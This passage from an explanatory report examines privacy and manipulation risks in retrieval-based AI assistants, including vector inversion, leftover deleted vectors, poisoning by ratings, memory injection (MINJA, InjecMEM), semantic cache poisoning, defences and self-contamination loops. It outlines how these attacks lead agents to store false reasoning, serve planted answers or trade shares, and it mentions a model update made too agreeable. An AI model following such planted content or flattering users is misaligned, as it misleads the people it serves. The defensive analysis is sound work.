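The health-related texts were chatbot prompts selected by keywords such as "symptom" and "vaccine", not patient records. Many begin in similar ways, which may have made them easier to recover. The researchers trained each attack once and gave no confidence intervals. They also ran no comparison without the embedding, so the test doesn't show how much of the recovered text the network could have guessed without it. This matters more for partial overlap than for exact matches, since a network without the embedding would rarely guess a whole sentence of 60 characters.

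The length limit matters most for an ordinary retrieval index. An 800-token chunk is about 40 times as long as the texts tested. OpenAI's file search also stores 256 numbers per chunk, whereas the test used 1,536. Exact recovery is probably much rarer under those conditions, though a name or a subject might still be recoverable. Short texts such as chat messages, ticket titles and cached questions are closer to what the researchers tested.

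### Defences for stored vectors

Noise is a poor defence against inversion because it also damages retrieval. When Zhang and colleagues added a little noise to embeddings, ZSinvert worked almost as well as before. Ten times as much noise roughly halved its F1 scores on some models but made the embeddings useless for search. Another defence multiplies all embeddings by a secret number. Feng, Ma and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* that an attacker can undo this by rescaling every vector to length 1.

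Feng and colleagues have a language model write several questions that each document could answer, then store the embeddings of those questions instead of the document's own. An attacker who inverts a stored embedding gets a question about the document, not its text. In their tests, vec2text recovered on average about 27% of the words, measured by ROUGE-1, or 34% when the attacker knew how the defence worked. Search quality stayed close to an undefended system's. The method reduces the leak but does not end it, and a generated question can contain a customer's name.

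### Deleted vectors that stay on disk

Removing a node from an HNSW graph can cut the paths that searches follow to other nodes. Many systems therefore use soft deletion, which marks the entry as deleted and drops it from search results but leaves its vector in the file. This stops a poisoned passage from affecting new searches, but it doesn't protect a customer's address from someone who can read the disk.

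In *Ghost Vectors*, Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026) tested three HNSW implementations in June 2026. They loaded 5,000 Wikipedia texts into each, deleted 500 and examined what remained.

| System | Result |
|---|---|
| ChromaDB | Searches no longer returned the 500 entries, but the researchers read all 500 vectors from the index file |
| FAISS | The index type they used has no delete function, so all 5,000 vectors remained |
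| Weaviate | They could not extract vectors; disk use grew from 52.5 to 55.4 MB after deletion |

The ChromaDB result is the clearest. FAISS is a software library, and this part of it doesn't offer deletion, so any application built on it has to hide or rebuild the entries itself. For Weaviate, the growth in disk use is consistent with the vectors still being there but doesn't prove that they are.

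The attacker must be able to read the raw storage files, for example as an insider or through a misconfigured cloud folder or a stolen backup. A customer who can only ask the assistant questions cannot do this.

The researchers then ran vec2text on the deleted vectors. The average ROUGE-L score was 20.7 for ChromaDB and 16.7 for FAISS, so most of the wording was lost. These scores overstate the recovery, because vec2text still wrote fluent, generic text that scored about 7 when the researchers added so much noise that a vector kept no relation to the original.

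Some personal details survived better than the wording:

| Records | Share recovered |
|---|---|
| 98 Wikipedia texts about living people | Places 46.4%, affiliations 44.7%, personal names 25.5%, organizations 6.2% |
| 1,000 invented clinical records | Gender 73.4%, first names 65.0%, surnames 49.9%, diagnoses 28.0%, dates of birth 0%, record numbers 0% |

A guess at gender would often be right, so the surnames are stronger evidence. When the researchers gave vec2text 200 random vectors, it produced many names but never the right surname. They also picked 50 deleted Wikipedia texts whose names and places appeared nowhere in the remaining index, and recovered such details from nine of them. Those details must have come from the deleted vectors or from vec2text's training.

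Results on real clinical text were much weaker, with a ROUGE-L score below 1 on intensive care notes. The score rose to 23.2 after the researchers retrained the corrector on medical text and searched more widely, but that figure covers only the records they retained.

The test by Chakraborttii and colleagues doesn't establish their other claim, that an attacker needn't know which embedding model the company used. They used other models to measure how similar text reconstructed from GTR vectors was to the originals, but they didn't invert those models' vectors. On OpenAI embeddings, their attack scored only 2. An attacker would need a version of vec2text trained for the right model, such as the one Elaasar and Lopes built, or a method like ZSinvert.

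### Discarding the key

Chakraborttii and colleagues propose making deleted vectors unreadable through a form of cryptographic erasure they call epoch key rotation. Each user's records have an encryption key. When the user asks for deletion, the system encrypts the vectors and discards the key, leaving data that looks like random noise. In their prototype, this took 2.5 milliseconds for 500 vectors, and vec2text then recovered nothing from them.

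The method works only if the key is unrecoverable. The researchers found that an ordinary delete command in SQLite, a common small database, can leave a key recoverable from unused parts of the file, so they recommend keeping keys in separate, protected hardware. The encrypted entries also stay in the graph, and top-ten recall fell to 90.4%, so the team still has to clean up the index periodically.

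Vectors that someone copied before the key was discarded remain readable. The researchers make the same objection to rebuilding the index, and their comparison doesn't count a rebuild as removing data. But a rebuild from the remaining records leaves the deleted vectors out of the new file, and if the company then securely erases the old file, the live system no longer has them. For the invented company, whose 200,000 chunks cost at most about $21 to embed, regular rebuilds may be simpler than managing a key for every customer. Neither method removes readable vectors from old backups.

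The system also issues a record of each deletion, signed with the company's own key, that contains the user's identifier, the old and new key numbers and the time. An auditor can use the signature to check that the company issued the record and that nobody altered it later, but can't use it to confirm that the company destroyed every copy of the old key or the data.

### The right to erasure

Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people a right, on certain grounds and with exceptions, to have an organization erase their personal data "without undue delay". In Chakraborttii and colleagues' interpretation, which is not a court ruling, soft deletion may fall short of this requirement because the vectors remain recoverable.

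Much would depend on whether a leftover vector still counts as personal data, which depends on whether someone could reasonably use it to identify a person. The experiments don't settle this for all vectors, since the attack found half the surnames in short, regular records but almost nothing in real clinical notes until the researchers adapted it. Better inversion methods could also let someone identify a person from a vector that a company had judged harmless years earlier.

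A company can reduce its legal risk before courts settle the question. When a customer asks for erasure, the company needs to find the ticket, its chunks, their embeddings, any cached answers or stored conversations that repeat them, and the backups that contain them. It should hide the index entry at once. For the rest, it can set a date for the next rebuild, which will drop the vector, and a date for the last backup containing the vector to expire.

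## Can users manipulate the system through feedback and memory?

A customer of the invented company can affect other people's answers through clicks, ratings, stored conversations and cached answers, without editing any document.

| Channel | What the system stores | Whose answers can change | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks | Click counts for each source | Anyone whose questions bring up those sources | An ordinary account, or control over other users' clicks for the strongest theoretical attacks |
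| Ratings | Votes on answers, which a provider may use for training | Every user of the retrained model | An account that can ask questions and vote |
| Memory | Past questions with the agent's reasoning or replies | Everyone who shares the memory | The ability to ask questions or to put text where the agent will read it |
| Cached answers | The embedding of a question and the answer to it | Everyone who shares the cache | The ability to ask questions |

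### Clicks

Suppose the assistant lists its sources under each answer and the company counts which ones customers open. A ranker, the software that orders search results, can learn from these counts while it runs. In each round it shows a few items, records the clicks and updates its estimate of how appealing each item is. It has to allow for the fact that people look at the top of a list more than the bottom. A common model multiplies two probabilities:

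$$\Pr[\text{click on item } a \text{ at position } k] = \chi_k \, \alpha_a$$

Here $\chi_k$ is the chance that a user looks at position $k$, and $\alpha_a$ is the chance that item $a$ appeals to someone who sees it.

The ranker must also try out items it knows little about. Many rankers do this with an upper confidence bound (UCB), which adds a bonus for uncertainty to each item's click rate. Without the correction for position, the score has the form

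$$\text{score}_a = \hat{\mu}_a + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N_a}}$$

where $\hat{\mu}_a$ is the click rate so far, $N_a$ is the number of times the item has appeared, $t$ is the number of rounds and $c$ is a constant.

If the correct refund page and an outdated one have each appeared 400 times, with 120 and 20 clicks, their click rates are 30% and 5%. Someone could raise the outdated page's rate to 30% by making it appear 143 more times and clicking it every time (163 out of 543). A simple program could do this in an afternoon if the company counted every click from the same account.

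Two theoretical papers from 2023 show how far such manipulation can go. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Online Learning to Rank with Click Feedback*, begin with a UCB algorithm that shows one of $L$ items in each round. Their attacker removes clicks from the other items until the target looks better than all of them. With high probability, the number of rounds in which the algorithm then shows the target, out of $T$, is at least

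$$T - (L-1)\left(1 + \frac{3}{\Delta_0^2}\log T\right)$$

The attacker chooses $\Delta_0$, the margin by which the other items' apparent click rates should fall below the target's. The number of altered clicks grows only in proportion to $\log T$, so it becomes a vanishing share of the traffic. With ten items and a margin of 0.1, the formula gives these minimum shares:

| Rounds | Guaranteed share of rounds that show the target |
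|---|---|
| 10,000 | No guarantee |
| 100,000 | 69% |
| 1,000,000 | 96.3% |
| 10,000,000 | 99.6% |

The attack might still work over 10,000 rounds, but the theorem doesn't prove that it would. A support assistant with modest traffic could run for a long time before the theorem applied to it. Zuo and colleagues extend the analysis to ranked lists and to rankers whose algorithm the attacker doesn't know.

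Wang, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2023) prove in *Adversarial Attacks on Online Learning to Rank with Stochastic Click Models* that an attacker can put the target in first place in almost all rounds, and that the amount of manipulation required again grows more slowly than the number of rounds. In one strategy, the attacker spends an initial period reporting a click on the target whenever it appears and deleting all other clicks, then stops. This works against two rankers that sort items into better and worse groups as evidence accumulates, so false evidence from the start can have a lasting effect.

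Both papers assume that the attacker sees the clicks in every round and can change them before they reach the ranker. An ordinary customer can't do that. Even a click farm, which pays people or runs programs to produce clicks, can add clicks but not delete other people's. Wang and colleagues also describe malware in a browser extension that alters the list on a user's screen, so that the ranker credits clicks to the wrong items, but this would affect only people who installed it. A company therefore can't use the theorems to work out how many fake accounts it would take to change a page's rank in a live product.

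### Ratings

A company can use ratings to rank chunks, as it can with clicks, but model providers also train models on ratings. This makes a different attack possible, which Hilel, Andreas and colleagues tested in the laboratory in *LLM Hypnosis* (2025). The attacker can't write the model's answers, but can get the model to sometimes produce a true statement and sometimes a false one, and then vote for the false one. After training on these votes, the model is more likely to prefer the false statement in other contexts too.

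The researchers used Zephyr-7B-beta, a small open model, and KTO, a training method that learns from thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. Of the 2,000 rated answers in the training set, 200 came from the attacker and the rest from a public dataset that stood in for ordinary users. The false statements described things that don't exist, such as a jungle animal called a "wag". In a test with two options per question, the model preferred the attacker's statement 5% of the time before training and 51% or 65% of the time afterwards, depending on the version of the attack. Since guessing would give 50%, the weaker version left the model with roughly no preference between the two statements. When the attacker could write the training examples directly, the figure reached 97%.

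A second experiment used false headlines about companies and the economy, with 240 training runs for each mix of ratings. With 2,000 ordinary ratings, adding 1,000 false ones raised the model's preference for the false headlines from 27% to 85%. With 10,000 ordinary ratings, adding 1,000 false ones raised it from 32% to 73%, although they made up only 9% of the total. In a third test, false ratings led the model to prefer insecure code 53% of the time, up from at most 3%, but the attacker supplied 40% of the ratings. Scores on a general knowledge test barely changed.

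The version of *LLM Hypnosis* for ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, reports that the effect also occurs with DPO, another common training method. The experiments still have other limits. A two-option test doesn't show how often the model would state the false claim to a user unprompted. Zephyr had also already trained on the dataset that represented ordinary users, so it had little left to learn from those ratings, and they may have diluted the attack less than fresh ratings would. Finally, the simulated provider didn't filter the votes it trained on.

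An attacker could supply a large share of the votes on one topic, even if those votes were a tiny share of the total on a large service, because people rarely vote and few of their votes concern any one topic. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 0.1% of messages from Meta's deployed chatbot received a "love" reaction. At that rate, 20,000 answers about refunds would receive about 20 genuine votes, and someone who added 20 false ones would supply half the votes. Other kinds of vote may be more common, since a love reaction requires the user to press and hold a message.

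To get enough positive examples, Meta's method also raised the share of loved messages in the training data from 0.1% to 10%, so each reaction, honest or false, counted about a hundred times as much relative to messages without one. Han and colleagues left adversarial examples in the data and relied on a separate safety score to limit the damage.

Honest votes can also train a model badly. In a live test, the version that Meta trained hardest on love reactions received 28% more of them but scored lower on helpfulness and safety. Strong training for reactions could also make the model add farewells that attract them, such as "Bye! Sending Love!" In 2025, OpenAI withdrew a model update that user feedback had helped make too agreeable.

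Training on ratings changes the model's weights, not the retrieval index, so the provider would have to restore earlier weights or retrain the model to undo the attack. If the provider uses votes only to rank chunks, it can delete the false votes and recalculate the ranking.

### Memory

An AI agent, a system that plans and carries out tasks with a language model, often stores past tasks and retrieves similar ones as examples. Some attacks on this memory, such as AgentPoison, require the attacker to write to the store directly. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduced MINJA, an attack in which the attacker only has to ask the agent ordinary questions.

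The attacker adds a false claim to a question, for example that one patient's records are now under another patient's number. The agent repeats this claim in its reasoning, and the system stores the question and reasoning together. The attacker asks again with less and less of the added text, until the stored question looks ordinary. When someone later asks about the first patient, the agent retrieves the stored questions and reasoning, follows that reasoning and looks up the wrong patient.

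The researchers tested a shopping agent, a medical records agent and a question-answering agent, all running on GPT-4 or GPT-4o. On average, 98.2% of the attack questions made the agent produce the malicious reasoning the attacker wanted it to store. Later questions about the chosen patient, drug, product or term produced the attacker's reasoning 76.8% of the time on average, ranging from 57% for patient numbers to 99% for products in the shopping agent with GPT-4o.

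These rates depend on all users sharing a memory that holds few other records. In most tests, the attacker asked 15 questions, each in several versions, while other users asked 50. When the number of questions from other users rose from 25 to 100, the attack's success rate on one set of hospital records fell from 69% to 31%. On the other hospital dataset and in the shop, it stayed above 80%. The tests don't show what would happen in a memory with many thousands of conversations.

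Giving each customer a separate memory would confine an attacker's records to the attacker's own account. Dong and colleagues object that someone could hijack an account, but it would have to belong to the particular person the attacker wanted to mislead. Hijacking that account is much harder than asking questions from one's own.

*InjecMEM* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reduced the attack to a single message. Part of the message covers a broad topic, such as health, so that later questions on the topic retrieve the message. The other part is a short string that makes the language model give a fixed answer. The researchers needed full access to a copy of the model to find this string, but not to the memory.

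Their main target was MemoryOS, a memory system for agents, running on the small open model Qwen2.5-7B. The planted message appeared in the context for 61% of the first questions on its topic, and for 35% of questions across the first 50. Once the message was retrieved, the model gave the attacker's answer 76.6% of the time. End to end, the attack succeeded 35.6% of the time on MemoryOS and 18.1% on MemGPT, another memory system. A string made for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model failed completely on the 3- and 14-billion versions. A string made for two sizes together worked on the 14-billion version 64% of the time once it was retrieved.

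In this test too, the "benign users" shared a store with the attacker. Tian and colleagues also describe how an attacker could reach a private memory. A compromised tool passes the agent an email containing planted text, and the agent stores the text, which can keep affecting answers after someone repairs the tool. Separate accounts don't prevent this. Microsoft has reported attempts to plant memories in real assistants.

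### Filtering what the agent remembers

Dong and colleagues tried using GPT-4o to screen incoming questions. With an instruction written for the medical attack, it caught 131 of 135 malicious questions on one hospital dataset but none of the 135 in the shop. With a general instruction to flag anything risky, it caught 123 on the hospital data and 53 in the shop, but it also flagged 34 of 50 harmless hospital questions.

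*MIND* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) checks memories when the agent retrieves them. It relies on the observation that a malicious memory tends to pull the agent away from the user's original request. A language model reads the conversation with the retrieved memory added, and a small network compresses the model's internal representation of that text together with the representation of the original request. A classifier then uses the result to decide whether to keep the memory. The researchers trained the filter on labelled examples from AgentPoison attacks and tested it on new AgentPoison triggers and on MINJA.

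The table averages the results over four language models. The AgentPoison column counts cases in which the agent's reasoning followed the attack. The perplexity filter removes text that is unusually hard for a language model to predict. The auditor is a language model that judges whether each memory is harmful.

| Defence | AgentPoison, reasoning | MINJA, injection | MINJA, end to end |
|---|---|---|---|
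| None | 72.8% | 49.7% | 30.9% |
| Perplexity filter | 67.6% | 50.7% | 28.6% |
| Language model auditor | 40.5% | 1.2% | 22.5% |
| MIND | 33.9% | 4.3% | 20.4% |

MIND stopped most MINJA injections, but the simpler auditor stopped more. The end-to-end rate fell from 31% to 20%, a much smaller drop than in the injection rate. These figures are averages, and results differed widely between models. Without any defence, MINJA injected its records 92% of the time with DeepSeek-V4 but only 3% of the time with Qwen3-8B, where a defence had little to improve.

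MIND's main advantage is speed. In the AgentPoison test, a task took 23 seconds on average with or without MIND, and 29 seconds with the auditor. To use MIND, a company needs labelled examples of attacks and a model whose internal representations it can read. For closed models such as GPT-4o mini, Liu and colleagues computed the representations with a small open model.

### Why a cache can serve the wrong answer

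A cache that reuses answers for similar questions is called a semantic cache. It returns a stored answer if the similarity between the new question and the old one reaches a threshold $\tau$:

$$\cos(\phi(q_{\text{new}}), \phi(q_{\text{old}})) \geq \tau$$

This avoids answering "How do I get a refund?" and "How can I get my money back?" separately. A cryptographic hash couldn't match the two questions, but embeddings can because they tolerate differences in wording. That tolerance also lets someone search for a different question whose embedding is close enough to count as a match.

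Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Similarity to Vulnerability*, express part of the problem as a bound. Let $h$ be the chance that the cache returns a particular stored answer, and $g$ the chance that this answer is right for an incoming question. Then

$$\Pr[\text{wrong answer} \mid \text{cache hit}] \geq 1 - \frac{g}{h}$$

If an answer suits 3% of questions and the cache returns it for 4%, at least a quarter of the customers who receive it get the wrong answer, even without an attacker. A lower threshold saves more computation but makes such errors more likely.

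The attacker asks a question that leads the model to give a harmful answer, and adds text at the end that moves the question's embedding close to that of a question another user is likely to ask. The system caches the answer, so the attacker never needs to write to the cache directly, and it can then return that answer when the other user asks their question. Restricting cached answers to people with equal access doesn't help, because the attacker and the other user may have the same permissions.

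A January 2026 study reported that 86% of victims' questions hit a planted entry, averaged over two kinds of cache in a laboratory system. In 82% of cases, the victim also received the attacker's content. The test used 50 questions from Natural Questions and the model Qwen3-8B. On commercial caching services, the hit rate was 81% for AWS Bedrock and 88% for Azure API Management.

The attacker has to guess the victim's question and plant the entry before the victim asks it, but doesn't need to know the cache's embedding model. Attacks prepared on one model and tested on another hit between 50% and 87% of the time, compared with at least 92% on the same model. In a demonstration with a financial agent, a customer asked about market news and the agent reused a cached instruction to sell 5,000 shares.

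Giving each user a separate cache stops this attack between users, but it also removes most of the savings, because customers of the invented company often ask the same questions as each other, while one customer seldom asks about refunds twice. Another defense keeps the cache shared and adds a secret string to every question before embedding it, which is meant to stop the attacker from predicting the key. This lowered the hit rate by at most 21 percentage points, so most attacks still worked.

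### Comparing the start of the answer

*LaCache* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, August 2026) proposed a stronger check. An attacker can freely word the planted question, which the victim never sees, but has less control over the answer. When a new question matches a cached one, a small language model therefore writes the first 20 tokens of a new answer, and the system returns the cached answer only if it begins similarly. Otherwise the main model writes a full answer and can reuse some of the 20 tokens.

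The researchers tested this against the attack by Zhang, Liu and colleagues and several other attacks, using 500 samples of each. The rate at which planted entries reached victims fell to nearly zero, while the cache kept more than 90% of its ordinary use. The saving would be smaller for the invented company, because the assistant would have to search the index before drafting the start of an answer about the company's refund terms.

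Liang and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the detection rate. If $p_2$ is the highest chance that the check mistakes two clearly different openings for similar ones, one check detects an attack with probability at least $1 - p_2$, and $m$ independent checks detect it with probability at least $1 - p_2^m$. At $p_2 = 0.1$, two checks would detect an attack with probability at least 99%.

The proof assumes that the harmful answer differs substantially from the right one and that the difference appears early. This is reasonable for a malicious link or an instruction to sell shares, but less so for a false refund rule. "You can request a refund within 14 days" and "You can request a refund within 40 days" differ in only one number, so the check would probably accept one in place of the other.

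### What a company would lose without feedback

The company could avoid many of these attacks by ignoring all feedback, but it would lose corrections that a language model can't supply. In September 2026, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend measured this loss in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*. They collected 1,000 cases from real conversations in which a user had complained about or corrected an answer, then asked models to improve the answer with and without the user's comment.

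| Model that revised the answer | Problem fixed without the comment | Problem fixed with the comment |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% |
| Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% |

The researchers used a language model to judge whether each revision had fixed the problem, but its verdicts on these conversations agreed only weakly with a human check. The same pattern appeared in 2,000 answers into which the researchers had introduced known errors, which makes the finding more secure. On those answers, the model's verdicts agreed well with people's, and comments raised the success rates from 86% to 96% for Gemini and from 43% to 78% for Qwen.

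The researchers then looked at cases where only the revision based on the comment had fixed the problem. When they asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to choose the better answer in the real conversations, it picked the corrected one only 34% of the time for Gemini's revisions and 54% for Qwen's. A company that replaced its customers' comments with an automatic quality check could therefore miss many of the errors customers report.

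The result applies to written comments, which carry more information than a click or a vote. The study didn't include malicious comments, and a model that follows a customer's correction may follow a false one just as readily.

### Limiting the influence of feedback

Capping votes per account makes it harder to sway the system with false feedback. In the refund example, one person with 20 votes can match 20 honest customers. If the company counts one vote per account on each topic, that person supplies one vote in 21, or about 5% of the signal, and needs 20 accounts to reach half. New accounts may be free, so the company could count only votes from customers who have placed an order. The same limit works for clicks, but it doesn't stop MINJA or a cache attack, which may take only a few questions.

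A delay gives the company time to look for patterns before feedback takes effect. If votes take effect only after a week, a reviewer can notice that 20 votes for one chunk came from new accounts within an hour. However, a patient attacker can spread the votes out, and the delay also holds up honest corrections. For a shared memory, the company could wait before letting other users retrieve a new record. Dong and colleagues point out that letting old memories fade doesn't help when an attacker acts just before the victim. A waiting period would block an attack timed that way.

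Independent review means that someone other than the person who gave the feedback decides whether to act on it. The shopping agent in the MINJA tests lacked this safeguard. It stored a task if the user who requested it was satisfied with the result, so an attacker could approve their own record. A language model is a doubtful substitute for a human reviewer, given how often Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to choose the corrected answer. The reviewer should check the disputed answer against the refund policy, not just decide which of two answers reads better.

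Because votes are rare, the company can have an employee review them. If 20,000 answers about refunds produce 20 honest votes and 20 false ones, reviewing them at five minutes each takes a little over three hours. The company can then use votes only to decide which chunks the employee checks, and leave the ranking unchanged until the check is complete.

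## Can a system contaminate its own index without an attacker?

A customer asks the invented company's assistant whether she can return a gift, and the assistant wrongly answers that gifts have a 60-day limit. A support agent pastes the answer into her ticket, and the next weekly update embeds the ticket. When another customer asks about gifts, the assistant retrieves its own mistake and repeats it, and the mistake may end up in a second ticket. An attacker who plants false memories by asking ordinary questions also relies on the system storing its answers and retrieving them later, but here the first error comes from the model.

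The loop can also run across the public web. Someone asks a chatbot for the best hiking boots and publishes the reply as an article. A search engine indexes the article, and the chatbot retrieves it when the next person asks.

### How a small preference grows

Suppose the assistant wrote 10% of the texts in a pool, and its answers draw on each of those texts twice as often as on a text by anyone else. Suppose also that the next round's pool mirrors what the answers used. If $p_n$ is the self-written share in round $n$ and $w$ is the preference, here 2, then

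$$p_{n+1} = \frac{w\,p_n}{w\,p_n + (1 - p_n)}$$

In the first round, the self-written texts have a weight of 2 × 0.10 = 0.20 and the others 0.90, so the new share is 0.20/1.10, or 18%.

| Round | Self-written share, preference of 2 | Self-written share, no preference |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 18% | 10% |
| 2 | 31% | 10% |
| 3 | 47% | 10% |
| 4 | 64% | 10% |

The ratio of self-written texts to other texts doubles each round, from 1:9 at the start to 16:9 after four rounds. After ten rounds, self-written texts would make up over 99% of the pool. Without a preference for self-written texts, reuse alone doesn't raise their share, although chance can move it up or down in a small pool.

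The model assumes that the preference stays constant, that no fresh human text arrives, that nobody removes anything and that the whole pool turns over in every round. The last assumption is far from true of the invented company, where one chunk in 40 changes each week. Even if every changed chunk mirrored what the answers had used, the share of self-written text would take almost three years to rise from 10% to 64%. The model also doesn't track whether a text is true, and a rising share does harm only if the self-written texts contain errors or crowd out something useful.

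### Two earlier simulations

Researchers have studied similar loops in recommender systems, which choose videos, products or news for a user. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues at Google's DeepMind, 2019) models a user whose interest in an item rises after each click on it and falls each time the item appears without a click. The paper proves that, under mild conditions, the user's interest in an item shown repeatedly drifts without limit.

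The study then simulated a system that showed five of 100 items at a time. Four of the five selection methods soon narrowed to the same few items, and only random selection avoided this. Adding a little random noise to perfect predictions made the user's interests drift faster, though the drift slowed as the noise increased. The best remedies were to keep showing some items at random and to add new items at a steady rate or faster. The simulation used one simulated user and no text, so only its feedback loop resembles that of a retrieval index.

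In *Spiral of Silence*, Chen, He and colleagues (2024) built the loop with documents and language models. They started with a human-written corpus and 200 questions from each of four benchmarks. Five language models each wrote a short document answering every question, and the researchers added these documents to the index. The models then wrote new answers using the search results, and the researchers added those to the index too, for ten rounds in all.

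The first addition of machine-written texts often helped the search find right answers. On TriviaQA, a benchmark of trivia questions, the top five results of a BM25 keyword search contained the right answer for 82% of questions, up from 62.5%. But the machine-written texts quickly filled 81 to 86% of the top-five places with the embedding model BGE and 20 to 58% with BM25. By the tenth round, less than 10% of the top 50 results were human-written, and the search found right answers less often than it had in the first round.

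The models' average accuracy was about the same at the end as at the beginning, but the documents they retrieved changed. Nearly all of the top five documents came to contain the right answer for questions the models answered correctly, while almost none did for the other questions. Few answers still switched between right and wrong from one round to the next, so early errors tended to stay.

As in a real index, human documents stayed in the simulation's corpus and competed with the new ones. However, the simulation added no new human documents, and five models wrote about every question in every round, whether or not anyone would have published the result. The main models, such as GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-2, are long out of date, but in a variant that used stronger models in later rounds, the share of human documents in BM25's top five results on Natural Questions still fell from 78% to 6%.

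### Machine-written pages that rank well

*Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web* (Yu, Kim and Kim, February 2026) measured how strongly search favours machine-written text from a newer model. The researchers, who work at the South Korean search engine company NAVER, collected ten web pages through Google for each of 1,000 MS MARCO questions. They then added one machine-written text per question in each round, until 20 of them made up 67% of each question's pool.

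The test had two versions, both using texts written by the small model GPT-5-nano. In the first, the model combined existing pages into articles designed to rank well in search. In the second, it wrote attention-grabbing drafts and replaced correct facts with plausible wrong ones. The table shows how the machine-written share of the top ten results changed as the machine-written share of the pool grew, with either BM25 or a language model as the ranker.

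| Added texts | Ranker | 33% of pool | 50% of pool | 67% of pool | Share of citations at 67% | Correct answers, start and end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-optimized | BM25 | 43% | 68% | 81% | 87% | 68%, 68% |
| Search-optimized | Language model | 45% | 76% | 80% | 82% | 68%, 70% |
| Deliberately false | BM25 | 14% | 24% | 19% | 0.5% | 68%, 66% |
| Deliberately false | Language model | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 0% | 68%, 68% |

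When half of the pool was machine-written, an optimized text was two to three times as likely to reach the top ten as an original page, so the preference of 2 in the worked model is realistic for such text. The preference was partly justified, because a stronger model judged 67% of the optimized texts correct, compared with 52% of the original pages. Users lost variety more than accuracy, since the new articles only recombined the same ten pages.

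Yu and colleagues conclude that the language model ranker can detect and suppress the false texts. But their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of falsehood. GPT-5-nano wrote the optimized texts from the original pages and included their distinctive keywords, but wrote the false ones without those pages. The rankers may have demoted the false texts partly because they matched the questions less well. The assistant's wrong answer about gifts would be more like the optimized texts, because the assistant wrote it from the company's own pages, using their vocabulary.

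The researchers measured the preference that drives the loop, on at most 30 documents per question. They prepared all the texts in advance and never put answers back into the pool, so they didn't run the loop itself.

### When a model retrieves its own articles

A model may favour its own writing more than it favours machine-written text in general. In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith tested this in August 2026 with 1,528 simulations on 1,019 questions. Both work at Graphite Growth, which has a tool for tracking the prompts people give to AI systems. In each round, a model answered one question ten times from a set of web pages, then expanded one or more of its answers into articles. These articles became available as sources in the next round.

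Some questions asked for comparisons, such as who the best streamers on the video site Twitch are. Simulations with these questions counted as collapsed if all ten answers named the same people or products. The other questions asked for advice, such as how to improve one's personal branding, and their simulations counted as collapsed if GPT-5.2 judged every sampled pair of answers to be paraphrases. By these measures, 1,216 simulations (79.6%) collapsed. The table compares the three designs on the same questions with GPT-5.2 Chat.

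| Design | What happens in each round | Comparisons collapsed, start and end | Advice collapsed, start and end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace All | New articles replace every source | 3%, 88% | 30%, 91% |
| Replace One | One article replaces one original page | 3%, 88% | 21%, 95% |
| Search | One article joins the pool, and a search picks ten chunks | 2%, 77% | 32%, 75% |

The Search design most resembles a real index because the original pages remain and compete for places. Of its 1,002 simulations, 754 (75%) ended in collapse. Most simulations with Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which used the Replace One design, also ended in collapse. The answers kept their variety when the researchers added no articles written by the model itself.

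Part of the loss comes from chance. Ten rolls of a die miss any given number about 16% of the time. If each number's share of those rolls becomes its odds on the next die, a missing number never returns. Names can drop out of the answers in the same way. When the researchers asked for the best video games of all time, *Half-Life* appeared in all ten of the first answers but in none by the tenth round.

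The model's preference for its own articles accounts for more of it. After the model had added one article to the sources, it cited that article 38.9% of the time, other AI-generated pages 9.4% of the time and human-written pages 7.4% of the time. Among sources that GPT-5.2 had given full marks for directness, organization and relevance, the rates were 38.2% for self-written articles and 13.3% for original pages, so these qualities explain only part of the gap. Druck and Smith couldn't tell whether the model favoured its own style or text that gave the answer it would have given anyway.

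Answers can collapse, or lose variety, without becoming less accurate. The study didn't measure accuracy, and it left out factual questions, where all the answers should agree. A company wants its answers about refunds to be identical, as long as they are right. The loss of variety matters more to someone who asks which product to buy, because some good options may disappear from every answer.

In each of Druck and Smith's simulations, one model wrote all the new articles, every article answered the same question, and no new human pages were added. The public web is more varied. A company's support index could be closer to the simulation, since the company may have one wiki page on refunds and hundreds of tickets in which its assistant has answered the same refund question.

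The study's only measurement of a live product covers the pages ChatGPT cited for these questions. The detector GPTZero classified 38.9% of them as wholly or partly AI-generated in January 2026 and 42.7% in June. These figures don't show how many of the pages came from ChatGPT's own models, or whether ChatGPT's answers have become more alike.

### Storing answers inside one organization

An AI agent that takes notes for later use can create the same loop in its own memory. In *ConsistencyGate*, Zhang and Li (2026) of Florida State University give the example of an agent that is told in a conversation that Alice graduated in 2012 but stores the year as 2015. They point out that systems often decide what to store by relevance, novelty or recency, and that none of these would catch the mistake.

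The correct and incorrect versions are both about Alice's education, so they are equally relevant to a question about it. If the memory contains neither, they are equally novel, and they are equally recent because the agent would have written either one at the same moment. None of these scores depends on what the conversation said. A novelty check can even preserve the error by discarding a later correction as a near-duplicate.

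ConsistencyGate compares each note with its source instead. A language model rates how well the source supports the note, from 0 to 1, and the system stores the note if the average of $K$ ratings reaches a threshold $\tau$:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} s_k \geq \tau$$

The recommended settings are five ratings and a threshold of 0.7. In July 2026, Zhang and Li tested the method on equal numbers of true and false facts. The 50% contamination they report without the gate was therefore set by design and doesn't show how often real agents store false facts. These are the results with the model Qwen2.5-32B:

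| Test | False share of stored facts, with the gate | True facts rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Short synthetic texts | 1.2% | 0% |
| LoCoMo-Contam (long conversations) | 34.1% | 42% |
| MSC-Contam (shorter conversations) | 36.7% | 7% |

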